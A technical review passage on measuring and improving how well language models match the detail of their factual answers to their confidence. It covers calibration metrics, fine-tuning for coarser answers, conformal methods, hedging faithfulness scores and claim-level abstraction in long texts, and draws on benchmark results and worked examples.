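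The training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant seems to make it more overconfident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after this training on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers with a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common, while correct answers at that level increased by a smaller factor. By the paper's counts, 96% to 97% of these high-probability answers were right before the training and 74% to 89% afterwards.

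Sampling did not expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that a trained model had got confidently wrong, 68% of the errors came back identically. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's errors were identical in all ten samples. The two figures are compatible because the second study used a different test and counted errors of any confidence. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses most confident errors, though only some errors overall.

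Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, likewise conclude that detection methods measure consistency, not correctness. They found over 50% inconsistency across prompts on tests such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Sampling answers to several wordings of a question can therefore reveal uncertainty that repeating one wording would miss, but it won't reveal an error that the model repeats for every wording.

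### Checking the estimates level by level

To test how reliable the confidence estimates are, an evaluator needs questions with known answers that weren't used to choose the method or threshold. For each question, the evaluator records the model's value and confidence at every level and marks each value right or wrong. If the reference answer gives only a year, the evaluator has to leave the day and month unmarked.

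Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Calculating the error for all levels of detail together can hide large errors. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 100 answers that name a day, of which 50 are right, and to 100 answers that name a year, of which 90 are right. Together, 140 of the 200 answers are right, or 70%, so the calibration error is zero. Calculated separately, it is 20 percentage points at each level. The model is overconfident about days and underconfident about years, so a single confidence threshold would allow too many days and too few years.

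A model can be well calibrated at a level of detail even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find the errors. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut the errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Giving coarser answers instead of abstaining could recover part of that loss, but only if the model's confidence at the coarser levels is reliable.

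The evaluator should also report AUROC for each level, because a confidence measure can work at one scale and fail at another. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, a study of more than 50 models, found that confidence separated right from wrong better for whole lines of output than for single items within them, although lines and items aren't levels on an answer ladder. In the same study, reasoning before answering raised accuracy but made confidence worse at ranking answers, so the evaluator should use the same reasoning settings for this check as for the final evaluation.

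The number of questions limits how reliable such a check is. With 100 answers and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 4 points. Coarse levels need more questions because errors are rarer. If 98% of centuries are right, 100 answers will include only about two errors, too few for a meaningful AUROC. Testing five levels of one date doesn't provide five independent results, since a wrong century makes every finer level wrong too. Conformal methods, which use checked questions to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, are also limited by the number of questions.

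If the model is overconfident at one level, the evaluator can raise that level's threshold or map its confidence values to the accuracy measured for them, then test the correction on new questions. The corrected values may no longer follow the required order between levels, so the evaluator has to check that too. Reporting results for well-known and obscure subjects separately also helps, because a correction based on a mixture of the two could leave the model overconfident about famous people whose details it consistently gets wrong.

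## Testing whether detail follows confidence

Confidence estimates show how much detail a model could justify, but a good average score doesn't show that its answers follow those estimates. Ellinger and Groh took the birth and death dates that Ministral 3 3B gave for famous people and shortened them to the year. Accuracy rose from 38.36% to 74.53%. Average utility, multiplied by 100 and with a penalty of 1 for errors, rose from −23.8 to 15.0. This rule ignored the model's confidence. It shortened even the dates that the model reliably gets right, and it would keep the year even if the century were in doubt. A model that had only learned to answer with the year would show the same improvement.

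### Beating the best fixed level

A model that adapts its detail to its confidence should score higher than one that uses the same level of detail for every question, whichever level that is. Ellinger and Groh used this comparison to test whether fine-tuning can teach a model to adapt. The questions in their dataset, Vital Persons, are about when and where people on a Wikipedia list of important biographies were born and died. They started with 1,929 people, kept the 1,640 with usable records, and reserved a tenth of those for the final test, which gives about 320 test questions on dates and 250 on places.

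The researchers trained four open models, ranging from 1.2 billion parameters (LFM2.5-1.2B) to 31 billion (Gemma 4 31B). For each model, they used their 80% rule for agreement among samples to select a value, then rewrote the model's own answers to give that value. They trained the model on the rewritten answers so that it would choose the right level of detail in a single reply. No person appears in both the training and test questions, so the model can't do well by memorizing dates.

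The main baseline is the untuned model with a fixed cap on detail. The cap cuts answers finer than a set level back to that level and leaves coarser answers and abstentions unchanged. Ellinger and Groh set the cap at the level that gave the highest utility on the test questions, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The table shows utility multiplied by 100, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

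| Questions and model | Best fixed level | Utility with cap | Utility after fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, LFM2.5-1.2B | Century | 3.4 | 3.5 | +0.1 (−5.9 to 6.0) |
| Dates, Ministral 3 3B | Year | 15.0 | 29.6 | +14.6 (7.5 to 21.9) |
| Dates, Qwen3.5-9B | Year | 29.3 | 37.5 | +8.3 (−0.3 to 16.4) |
| Dates, Gemma 4 31B | Year | 29.9 | 15.5 | −14.3 (−24.4 to −4.7) |
| Places, LFM2.5-1.2B | Country | −7.8 | 9.5 | +17.3 (7.3 to 27.3) |
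| Places, Ministral 3 3B | Country | −4.0 | 4.8 | +8.9 (−0.7 to 18.5) |
| Places, Qwen3.5-9B | Country | −7.8 | 12.5 | +20.3 (9.5 to 31.0) |
| Places, Gemma 4 31B | City | 19.2 | 16.5 | −2.7 (−15.3 to 9.7) |

Fine-tuning does clearly better than the cap in three rows and clearly worse in one, Gemma on dates. In the other four rows, the interval includes zero. The baseline matters for LFM's dates, where fine-tuning raised utility by 77 points, but cutting every date back to the century would have raised it by almost the same amount.

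Gemma probably scored below the year cap on dates because of its training examples. The values that the 80% rule selected for Gemma had an average utility of 26.4 on a separate set of development questions, below the 29.9 that the year cap earned on the test. The two figures come from different people, but they suggest that even a model that followed the rule perfectly would not have beaten the cap. Requiring all 20 samples to agree would have raised the selected values' utility to 35.7, so Gemma seems to have repeated many wrong days and months in most, but not all, of its samples.

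On places, the cap is a weak baseline. Its utility is negative for the three smaller models, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would do better, with a score of 0. The fine-tuned models stay above zero, but they can also abstain more often than the original model did, which the cap doesn't allow. Ministral's improvement seems to come mostly from abstaining, since it answered 64% of the questions correctly with the cap and only half as many after fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of choosing the level of detail, an evaluator should also let the fixed-level baseline abstain when the model's confidence falls below a threshold.

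Ellinger and Groh also checked whether the gains came just from training a model on its own rewritten answers. When they trained LFM on single answers rewritten at the same level of detail, its utility fell slightly on both dates and places. When they trained it on the same number of questions with the values that most samples supported, its utility rose from −73.5 to 3.5 on dates and from −34.1 to 2.1 on places. The gain therefore comes from choosing the level of detail, including when to abstain.

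Methods that need no training sometimes did better than fine-tuning. DRAG, which merges 20 samples into one answer, scored 16.6 for Ministral on places, compared with 4.8 after fine-tuning. Gemma got its best score on places, 33.0, with a short instruction to give only as much detail as it was confident about. The same instruction lowered Ministral's score from −12.0 to −25.2, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

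### Whether low confidence leads to coarser answers

A fixed cap requires all the questions to share a ladder, and questions about authors or spouses don't. For these questions, Ellinger and Groh tested whether fine-tuning made answers coarser more often when the original model had been unsure. For example, LFM originally named Jean Racine as the author of the *Henriade*. After fine-tuning, it answered "a French author", which is correct because Voltaire wrote it.

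They used 2,654 GRANOLA-EQ questions of kinds not used in training, 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, and the 817 TruthfulQA questions. They measured confidence by the original model's average token log-probability. Within each type of question, they kept the lowest-confidence and highest-confidence quarters of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then judged whether the fine-tuned model's answer was less specific than the original model's.

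The comparison has to be made within one type of question because types differ in more than confidence. A model may be less confident about record labels than about authors, and coarse answers may also be easier to give about labels. Pooling the two types would then link low confidence to coarser answers even if confidence made no difference within either type. Ellinger and Groh used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a coarser answer depend on confidence while allowing each type its own baseline rate.

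The result is an odds ratio. If 40% of low-confidence answers become coarser, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.667. If 10% of high-confidence answers do, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111, and the odds ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 means that confidence makes no difference. The table gives the ratios based on GPT-6 Luna's judgments. The second figure in each cell is also adjusted for the original answer's length and level of detail, because a detailed answer has more room to become coarser. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that includes 1.

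| Model | GRANOLA-EQ | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 4.18 → 4.14 | 1.31 → 1.25 | 1.76 → 1.67* |
| Ministral 3 3B | 4.28 → 4.12 | 2.72 → 2.82 | 1.79 → 1.48* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.26 → 11.44 | 4.72 → 4.76 | 9.25 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.91 → 4.59 | 2.94 → 2.53 | 2.62 → 1.21* |

The odds ratios vary widely. If 10% of high-confidence answers became coarser, an odds ratio of 11.26 would mean that 56% of low-confidence answers did, while one of 1.31 would mean that 13% did.

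The controls barely change the results on GRANOLA-EQ and SimpleQA, but they weaken those on TruthfulQA, where three of the four intervals then include 1. TruthfulQA's small size makes its intervals wide, but the ratios also shrink, so much of the apparent effect there may come from differences between the original answers. With a second measure of granularity, based on Granuscore and word count, only Gemma's interval on TruthfulQA includes 1 after the controls.

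A high odds ratio shows that the detail in answers changes in the right direction, but not that it reaches the right level. It also doesn't reflect changes in abstention, because the regression leaves out any pair in which either answer is an abstention. After fine-tuning, Gemma's answers became coarser mainly where its confidence was low, but its errors on the GRANOLA-EQ questions more than doubled. The original model was right 25% of the time, wrong 24% of the time, and abstained on the rest, while the fine-tuned model was right 36% of the time and wrong 61% of the time.

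### Counting answers that are too fine or too coarse

A more direct test compares each answer with the finest level of detail that the model's confidence supports. The evaluator samples the model to find that level, collects its normal answer to the same question, and records whether the answer is finer, coarser or at the same level. The table below is an invented example with six birth dates and a threshold of 80%. The percentages show how often the samples agree at each level.

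| Person | Day | Month | Year | Decade | Finest supported | Model's answer | Always the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% | Day | Day (match) | Too coarse |
| B | 30% | 85% | 95% | 100% | Month | Day (too fine) | Too coarse |
| C | 10% | 25% | 90% | 100% | Year | Year (match) | Match |
| D | 5% | 15% | 85% | 100% | Year | Day (too fine) | Match |
| E | 5% | 10% | 40% | 90% | Decade | Decade (match) | Too fine |
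| F | 90% | 90% | 95% | 100% | Day | Year (too coarse) | Too coarse |

The model matches the supported level three times, is too fine twice and is too coarse once. Always giving the year matches twice, is too fine once and is too coarse three times. If the agreement figures are accurate probabilities, always giving the year has an expected utility of 0.30 per question, compared with 0.11 for the model. The model adapts its detail to some extent, but it loses more utility on its two unsupported days than it gains elsewhere. Giving the finest supported level every time would score 0.52.

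The evaluator should also compare the number of matches with a fixed-level baseline. For most of Gemma's dates, the exact day was the finest level supported under the 80% rule, so a version of Gemma that always gave the day would match the supported level on more than half of those questions without adapting. The count also depends on the threshold, so the evaluator should repeat it at several thresholds. At 90%, for example, the finest supported level becomes the year for person B and the decade for person D.

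Counting answers that are too detailed for the model's confidence separately from those that are too vague shows whether the model needs to be more cautious or could give more detail. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), a study of how AI agents can match the precision of their claims to the evidence, warns that a weak system could look trustworthy simply by being vague. It recommends reporting support precision, retained specificity and supported specificity together.

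These counts measure adaptation, not truth, so Gemma's wrong year for Harold Urey's birth would count as a match.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

A fixed 80% threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, as Gemma's dates show. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) instead set the threshold using questions with known answers. Their method widens answers until the average error rate falls to a chosen target.

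The method starts with 100 sampled answers to a question. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group becomes the starting answer. The method then adds other groups one at a time, closest in meaning first, so that each set contains the one before. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a set of neighboring years is much easier to describe than a scattered one.

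Next, a language model rewrites each set as a single claim that should be true of every answer inside the set and false of those outside. Jiang and colleagues had to present the set as the belief of someone who makes mistakes, because otherwise the model often ignored answers it judged false. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the most common answer was Kiev, which is wrong. The claim for a wider set was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong. The claim for the widest of the three sets left out "central or eastern" and was correct.

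The remaining choice is how many of the 100 samples a set must cover. Jiang and colleagues make it with a statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For every possible threshold, the procedure starts from the assumption that the error rate is above the target. If the calibration questions contain few enough errors to reject that assumption, the threshold passes. The guarantee has the form

P(average error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

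where ε is the target error rate and α is the accepted risk that an unlucky set of calibration questions lets a bad threshold through. With ε at 10% and α at 5%, for example, at least 95% of calibration sets would lead to a threshold whose true error rate is no more than 10%. Simpler methods require the error rate to fall steadily as answers widen. Learn-Then-Test doesn't, which is useful here because a rewritten claim doesn't always follow from the narrower one before it.

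Jiang and colleagues measured a claim's specificity as the negative logarithm of its probability given what the question already reveals. This has the same form as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, but a trained model estimates the probability, so nobody has to count possibilities. Jiang and colleagues replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that the estimate would not depend on facts the model had learned in training about those people. Specificity fell steadily as the sets grew. When they simply prompted a model to be less specific, it tended to go straight to uninformative claims, in which "someone" or "something" replaced the name.

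They tested the method with Llama3-8B-Instruct on SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the answers were not much vaguer than the target required. On SimpleQA, the widened answers were correct more often than GPT-4o's, which were correct 38.2% of the time, although GPT-4o had to give exact answers. GPT-4o also rewrote the claims, so some of its knowledge may have entered them.

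The accuracy guarantees on SimpleQA were also low. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues report target error rates between 55% and 95%. The method can meet an accuracy guarantee, but with this model and test the strongest guarantee was that 45% of the answers would be right.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over questions similar to those used for calibration. With a target of 10%, all the errors could be in answers about obscure people, while answers about famous people are always right. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all 100 samples, the method has no alternative to add, and the answer stays wrong. A reader therefore can't treat the target as the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

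Some of the widened answers are also of little use. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to do the rewriting in one step, and the earlier version of their paper shows its output for the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. When they asked for moderate confidence, the model gave the year. When they asked for higher confidence, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Giving the decade would have been safer than giving the year and far more useful than this answer.

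### Hedging as another way to match confidence

A model can also keep the full date and express doubt in words. Suppose it answers "probably 10 March 1879" when asked for Einstein's birth date. A score based only on the date treats this the same as "10 March 1879", so both lose a full point. "Probably 14 March 1879" earns the same full credit as the plain date. Even if a model hedged exactly the answers it was unsure of, its utility would not change, and its doubtful dates would still be counted as too detailed by the method described above.

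Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure that takes the wording into account. It compares two numbers for each statement in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the statement, judging only from how the answer puts it. Confidence is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the statement. The score is

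faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

In the earlier example with 20 samples of Einstein's birth date, 14 samples contradict 10 March 1879, so the model's confidence in that date is 0.30. Stating the date without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.30. If a reader takes "probably" to mean 70%, adding it raises the faithfulness to 0.60. The unhedged answer "1879" scores 0.90, because only two samples contradict it. Both hedging an answer and making it less specific can bring its decisiveness closer to the model's confidence.

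Averaging this score over a whole test would favor models that are usually confident, since they can score well without hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, average the score within each group, and average the ten results. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its score in each group equals its confidence there. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) likewise treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence.

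That baseline is too low. If a model hedged every answer as a 50% chance, its decisiveness would be off by 0.25 on average, and it would score 0.75 without adapting at all. As with the fixed year, the evaluator should compare the model with the best fixed hedge.

Models have scored poorly by this standard in published tests. Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models, which scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt tested for each dataset. Prompting models to reflect on their own certainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Two existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy made the wording much less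 faithful. On one dataset, one method lowered GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.13, and the other lowered it to 0.21.

The cMFG score can't detect coarsening, just as a score based only on the date can't detect hedging. Yona and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to give a less specific answer when uncertain, and scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. These scores don't show that the prompt failed, because cMFG gives each confidence group equal weight. If a model coarsens its doubtful answers and states them flatly, more of its answers fall in the high-confidence groups, but its score stays near 0.5. To credit both hedging and coarsening, an evaluator has to report faithfulness without this equal weighting, alongside utility, since "the 19th century", stated flatly, is perfectly faithful but gives little information.

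Training has produced larger gains than prompting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for stating a numerical confidence that matched the agreement among their samples. The training gave extra weight to answers that did this well and for which the model had also accurately predicted how good the match would be. A second model then turned the numbers into suitable hedges. Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83 on a revised version of cMFG designed for models whose confidence covers a narrow range. The models trained on one set of questions, and the gains carried over to nine others, including mathematics problems.

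The same comparison includes three larger commercial models, each with a *MetaFaith* prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. Newer and stronger models were available by late 2026, and these figures don't show how well those models match wording to confidence. The evidence on coarsening is even further behind the newest models, since the largest model that Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned has 31 billion parameters and they used GPT-6 Luna only as a judge. An evaluator can still run the fixed-level comparison and count mismatches on a commercial model, because both need only sampled answers and a set of questions with a known ladder. Ellinger and Groh's regression also needs token probabilities, but agreement among samples could replace them.

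## Scoring long answers with many claims

The measures so far score one answer to one question, such as a birth date. A biography contains many more claims. Goren and colleagues counted an average of 50 per biography in those they collected from five models. The model's confidence varies between claims, even within a sentence. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains three claims, and a model may have low confidence in the date but high confidence in her nationality and profession. A single confidence value for the whole text would hide these differences.

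Withholding a whole answer because some of its claims are doubtful also discards its supported claims. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions contained 11,705 claims, of which about 900 were unsupported. A rule that kept or withheld each answer as a whole removed about 770 of the unsupported claims but also about 3,570 supported ones, so more than four-fifths of the claims it removed were supported.

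### How Selective Abstraction edits a text

Goren and colleagues' method, Selective Abstraction, applies coarsening to each claim separately. The model that wrote the text also does the editing:

1. It splits the text into atomic claims, each giving one piece of information about one named thing, such as "Jennifer Coolidge is an actress".
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions, such as "born in Warsaw, Poland", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and states its confidence in each.
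4. The procedure keeps the finest version whose confidence is above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
5. The model writes a new text from the remaining claims alone.

One published example is a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The draft gave his birth as 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota, but he was born in New York in July 1899. With a threshold of 75%, the method changed the date to "the 1890s", which is correct, but kept St. Paul. At 98%, it kept the decade and dropped the birthplace. The draft also put his death in 1993, ten years too late. The method kept this error at 75%, and at 98% the new text said only that he was "an older adult" at the end of his life.

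The last step, rebuilding the text from its claims, could also introduce errors. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 500 rebuilt texts with the claims that went into them. About 95.6% of the claims were fully preserved and 0.2% were distorted, so most of the method's errors must arise earlier.

### Risk, coverage and the area under the curve

Goren and colleagues score an edited text by two numbers:

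risk = unsupported claims / all claims in the text

coverage = information in the edited text / information in the original text

The information in a text is the sum of the entity-count scores of its distinct claims. An AI agent measures the risk by searching Wikipedia for evidence on each claim and marking the claim unsupported if it finds none.

Suppose a model writes three claims about a mathematician who was born in Oxford and died in 1951. The figures are invented.

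| Claim | Confidence | Information | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a mathematician | 95% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Was born in London | 60% | 0.40 | No |
| → Was born in England | 90% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Died in May 1950 | 70% | 0.50 | No |
| → Died in 1950 | 85% | 0.40 | No |
| → Died in the 1950s | 98% | 0.20 | Yes |

The original text contains 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.20 units of information, and two of its three claims are wrong. The next table compares coarsening with deleting every claim below the threshold.

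| Threshold | Text after coarsening | Coarsening: risk | Coarsening: coverage | Deletion: risk | Deletion: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mathematician, London, May 1950 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 65% | Mathematician, England, May 1950 | 33% | 92% | 50% | 67% |
| 75% | Mathematician, England, 1950 | 33% | 83% | 0% | 25% |
| 87% | Mathematician, England, 1950s | 0% | 67% | 0% | 25% |

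A fair comparison of coarsening and deletion holds coverage equal. With 67% of the information left, coarsening has a risk of 0% and deletion has a risk of 50%. Deletion looks safer at a threshold of 75% only because it has removed nearly everything.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, makes this comparison across all levels of coverage:

AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

where φ is coverage and R(φ) is the risk at that coverage. A lower area is better. If straight lines join the points in the example, and the risk stays at zero below the lowest coverage shown, the area is 0.10 for coarsening and 0.30 for deletion.

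One weakness of coverage is that it counts the information in false claims. In the example, the invented month of death adds 0.50 to the original total. At the 87% threshold, coverage has fallen by a third, even though the correct information in the text has risen from 0.30 to 0.80. An evaluator who reports coverage should report the amount of correct information separately.

### Results against seven alternatives

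The five models were GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen3 models. Goren and colleagues gave them 183 requests for biographies from a test called FactScore, and 76 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects such as astronomy and computer science. They compared Selective Abstraction with seven alternatives:

- deleting claims below the threshold
- rewriting each doubtful claim once, without an ordered series of coarser versions
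- asking the model to revise its whole text
- repeating that revision up to four times
- asking the model to match its detail to its uncertainty as it writes
- merging five samples with DRAG
- having the model draft an answer and then verify it

Only deletion and claim-by-claim rewriting have a threshold that can be varied to produce a full curve. The table shows how much smaller the area was with Selective Abstraction.

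| Model | Deletion, FactScore | Deletion, LongFact | Rewriting, FactScore | Rewriting, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61% | 10.65% | 17.28% | 13.62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26% | 20.40% | −0.36% | 7.59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81% | 13.95% | 11.31% | 12.19% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.22% | 11.25% | 3.11% | 2.97% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.47% | 9.93% | 4.34% | 5.06% |
| Average | 20.68% | 13.24% | 7.13% | 8.28% |

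Coarsening beat deletion for every model on both tests. Claim-by-claim rewriting came much closer to coarsening than deletion did, and for gpt-oss-120b on FactScore it did about as well (the 95% interval for the difference is −2.10% to 2.39%). Rewriting each doubtful claim once seems to bring much of the benefit, although the two comparisons span different ranges of coverage, so their areas can't be subtracted.

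The published intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from resampling individual claims, which treats the claims in one biography as independent. If a model confuses two people, many of its claims will be wrong together. For gpt-oss-20b against rewriting on FactScore, the interval also doesn't contain the estimate. It runs from 16.38% to 22.96%, but the estimate is 11.31%.

The other five alternatives each give a single combination of risk and coverage, so Goren and colleagues compared risk at matching coverage. Averaged over the models, Selective Abstraction's risk was lower by 11 to 20 percentage points on FactScore and by 4 to 26 points on LongFact. The alternative that came closest to Selective Abstraction's risk was a single revision of the whole text. They also tried writing the threshold into the prompt, but on two models, thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% produced texts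 with much the same risk and coverage.

A large percentage improvement can still leave a poor text. In a timing test on ten biographies, 81% of gpt-oss-120b's claims lacked support. A threshold of 80% lowered the unsupported share to 64% and kept 76% of the information, but raised the average time from 109 to 281 seconds. Raising the model's reasoning effort instead lowered the unsupported share only to 79% and took 231 seconds.

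Some of these "unsupported" claims may be true, because Wikipedia doesn't record everything. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked biographies by other models against both web search results and the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web search supported. Goren and colleagues' agent could search all of Wikipedia, so it may have missed a smaller share of such claims, but its figures are still better for comparing methods than for estimating how often a model is wrong.

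### Choosing a threshold for a target risk

A user is more likely to want at most 10% of claims wrong than to want a confidence of 87%. To convert one into the other, Goren and colleagues use a calibration set of texts whose claims the agent has checked. For each claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the method would keep a correct version. This critical threshold is 0 if the original claim is right. In the three-claim example, it is 0 for the profession, 60% for the birthplace and 85% for the death. They then sort the n critical thresholds from lowest to highest and pick the one at position

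⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the target risk and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 claims and a target of 10%, that is the 90th.

This is a conformal method, like Conformal Linguistic Calibration. It guarantees that the risk on new claims will probably be within a small margin of the target if the new claims are exchangeable with the calibration claims, meaning that their order carries no information. Claims from the same biography make this assumption less plausible, for the same reason that they make the intervals above less reliable.

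The guaranteed error rate is also a share of all the original claims, including those removed, so the error rate among the claims a reader sees can be higher. For example, if a threshold removes 50 of 100 claims and 10 of the remaining 50 are wrong, the text meets a 10% target even though 20% of the claims left in it are wrong.

Goren and colleagues tested the procedure 100 times for each model and dataset, each time calibrating it on a fresh 30% of the prompts. They plot the average risk over all five models and describe it as consistently close to the target. They attribute some variation to the small samples. Because these are averages, the risk could be above the target for one model and below it for another. Thresholds chosen on LongFact and applied to FactScore gave a worse trade-off, though the risk still roughly matched the targets.

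### Asking for a level of factuality

*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Factuality-Controlled Generation, a task in which the user puts the target in the request. An answer meets a target of 90% if at least 90% of its facts are correct, and adherence is the share of answers that meet the target. This is stricter than averaging the risk across answers. If one ten-claim biography has no errors and another has two, the average risk is 10%, but only the first meets a 90% target.

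To build the training data, the researchers had Mistral-7B write biographies and GPT-4 split them into facts. They removed the facts in which Mistral had the least confidence until the rest met the target, then had GPT-4 merge the remaining facts into a new text. They trained Mistral on 3,302 such examples, with targets from 10% to 100%. The method only deletes facts and never makes them less specific. The table gives adherence to the target on biographies of 183 people who were not in the training data.

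| Target | No instruction | Target in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Prompting alone did not help, as Goren and colleagues also found when they put thresholds in prompts. Training helped, but the trained model still missed the target in at least three-quarters of its answers. It also handled intermediate targets badly. A user who wants 90% would do better to ask for 100%, since an answer with no errors meets both targets.

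A model could meet any factuality target by stating one safe fact, so Gong and colleagues also report informativeness. Their introduction defines it as the number of correct facts relative to the answer's length, but their metrics section counts all facts, correct or not. Under the second definition, a model can raise its informativeness by inventing facts. They report that the trained model gave slightly more information than the prompted one at the same level of factuality.

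### Fixed weights for fine and coarse claims

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* gives each claim three possible outcomes: keep it, replace it with one coarser version, or omit it. These have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0. The decision depends on how well the available evidence supports the claim, not on the model's own confidence. The main score is

utility = (total weight of supported claims − number of unsupported claims kept) / number of original claims

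This is the utility used for short answers, with an error penalty of 1, averaged over claims. In the three-claim example, the original text scores (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. Keeping "mathematician" and replacing the other two claims with "England" and "the 1950s" gives (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.73. Deleting those two original claims instead gives 1 / 3 = 0.33.

The method uses two thresholds, one for original claims and one for coarser versions. On calibration questions, it considers only pairs of thresholds for which the share of unsupported claims is very likely below 10%, and picks the pair with the highest utility. These are the results for GPT-5.4's 11,705 claims:

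| Rule | Claims kept | Supported | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen, preset thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Coarsen, with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

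The calibrated method beat deletion by only 0.011. The published totals imply that it coarsened about 260 claims, or 2% of the total, and kept almost exactly as many original claims as deletion did. Few claims needed coarsening because 92% were already sound. The preset thresholds coarsened about 2,100 claims and did worse than deletion, so coarsening too readily can do more harm than good.

The three proposals can score the same edit differently. If a model replaces "born on 3 March 1920" with "born in the 20th century", the claim's weight falls from 1 to 0.6, as it would for "born in March 1920". Gong and colleagues' count of facts doesn't change in either case. Goren and colleagues' coverage falls much further for the century than for the month, because many more people were born in the century.

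### What adding up claims misses

All three totals depend on how a program splits the text. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same claim extractor twice on the same texts, it returned identical lists for fewer than half of them. A count of facts rises by one if the program divides "American aviator" into "American" and "aviator". The entity-count score is less sensitive to such splits, because the information in independent facts adds up to the same total whether they are separated or combined.

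Claims in a biography often overlap, though. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28, so a text containing both could get 0.67, although the second claim adds nothing to the first. Removing duplicates may not catch this kind of overlap. Also, two claims that each fit only one person score 1 each, for a total of 2, even though either one is enough to identify the person. So the total for a long text is better read as a weighted count of claims than as a reduction in uncertainty.

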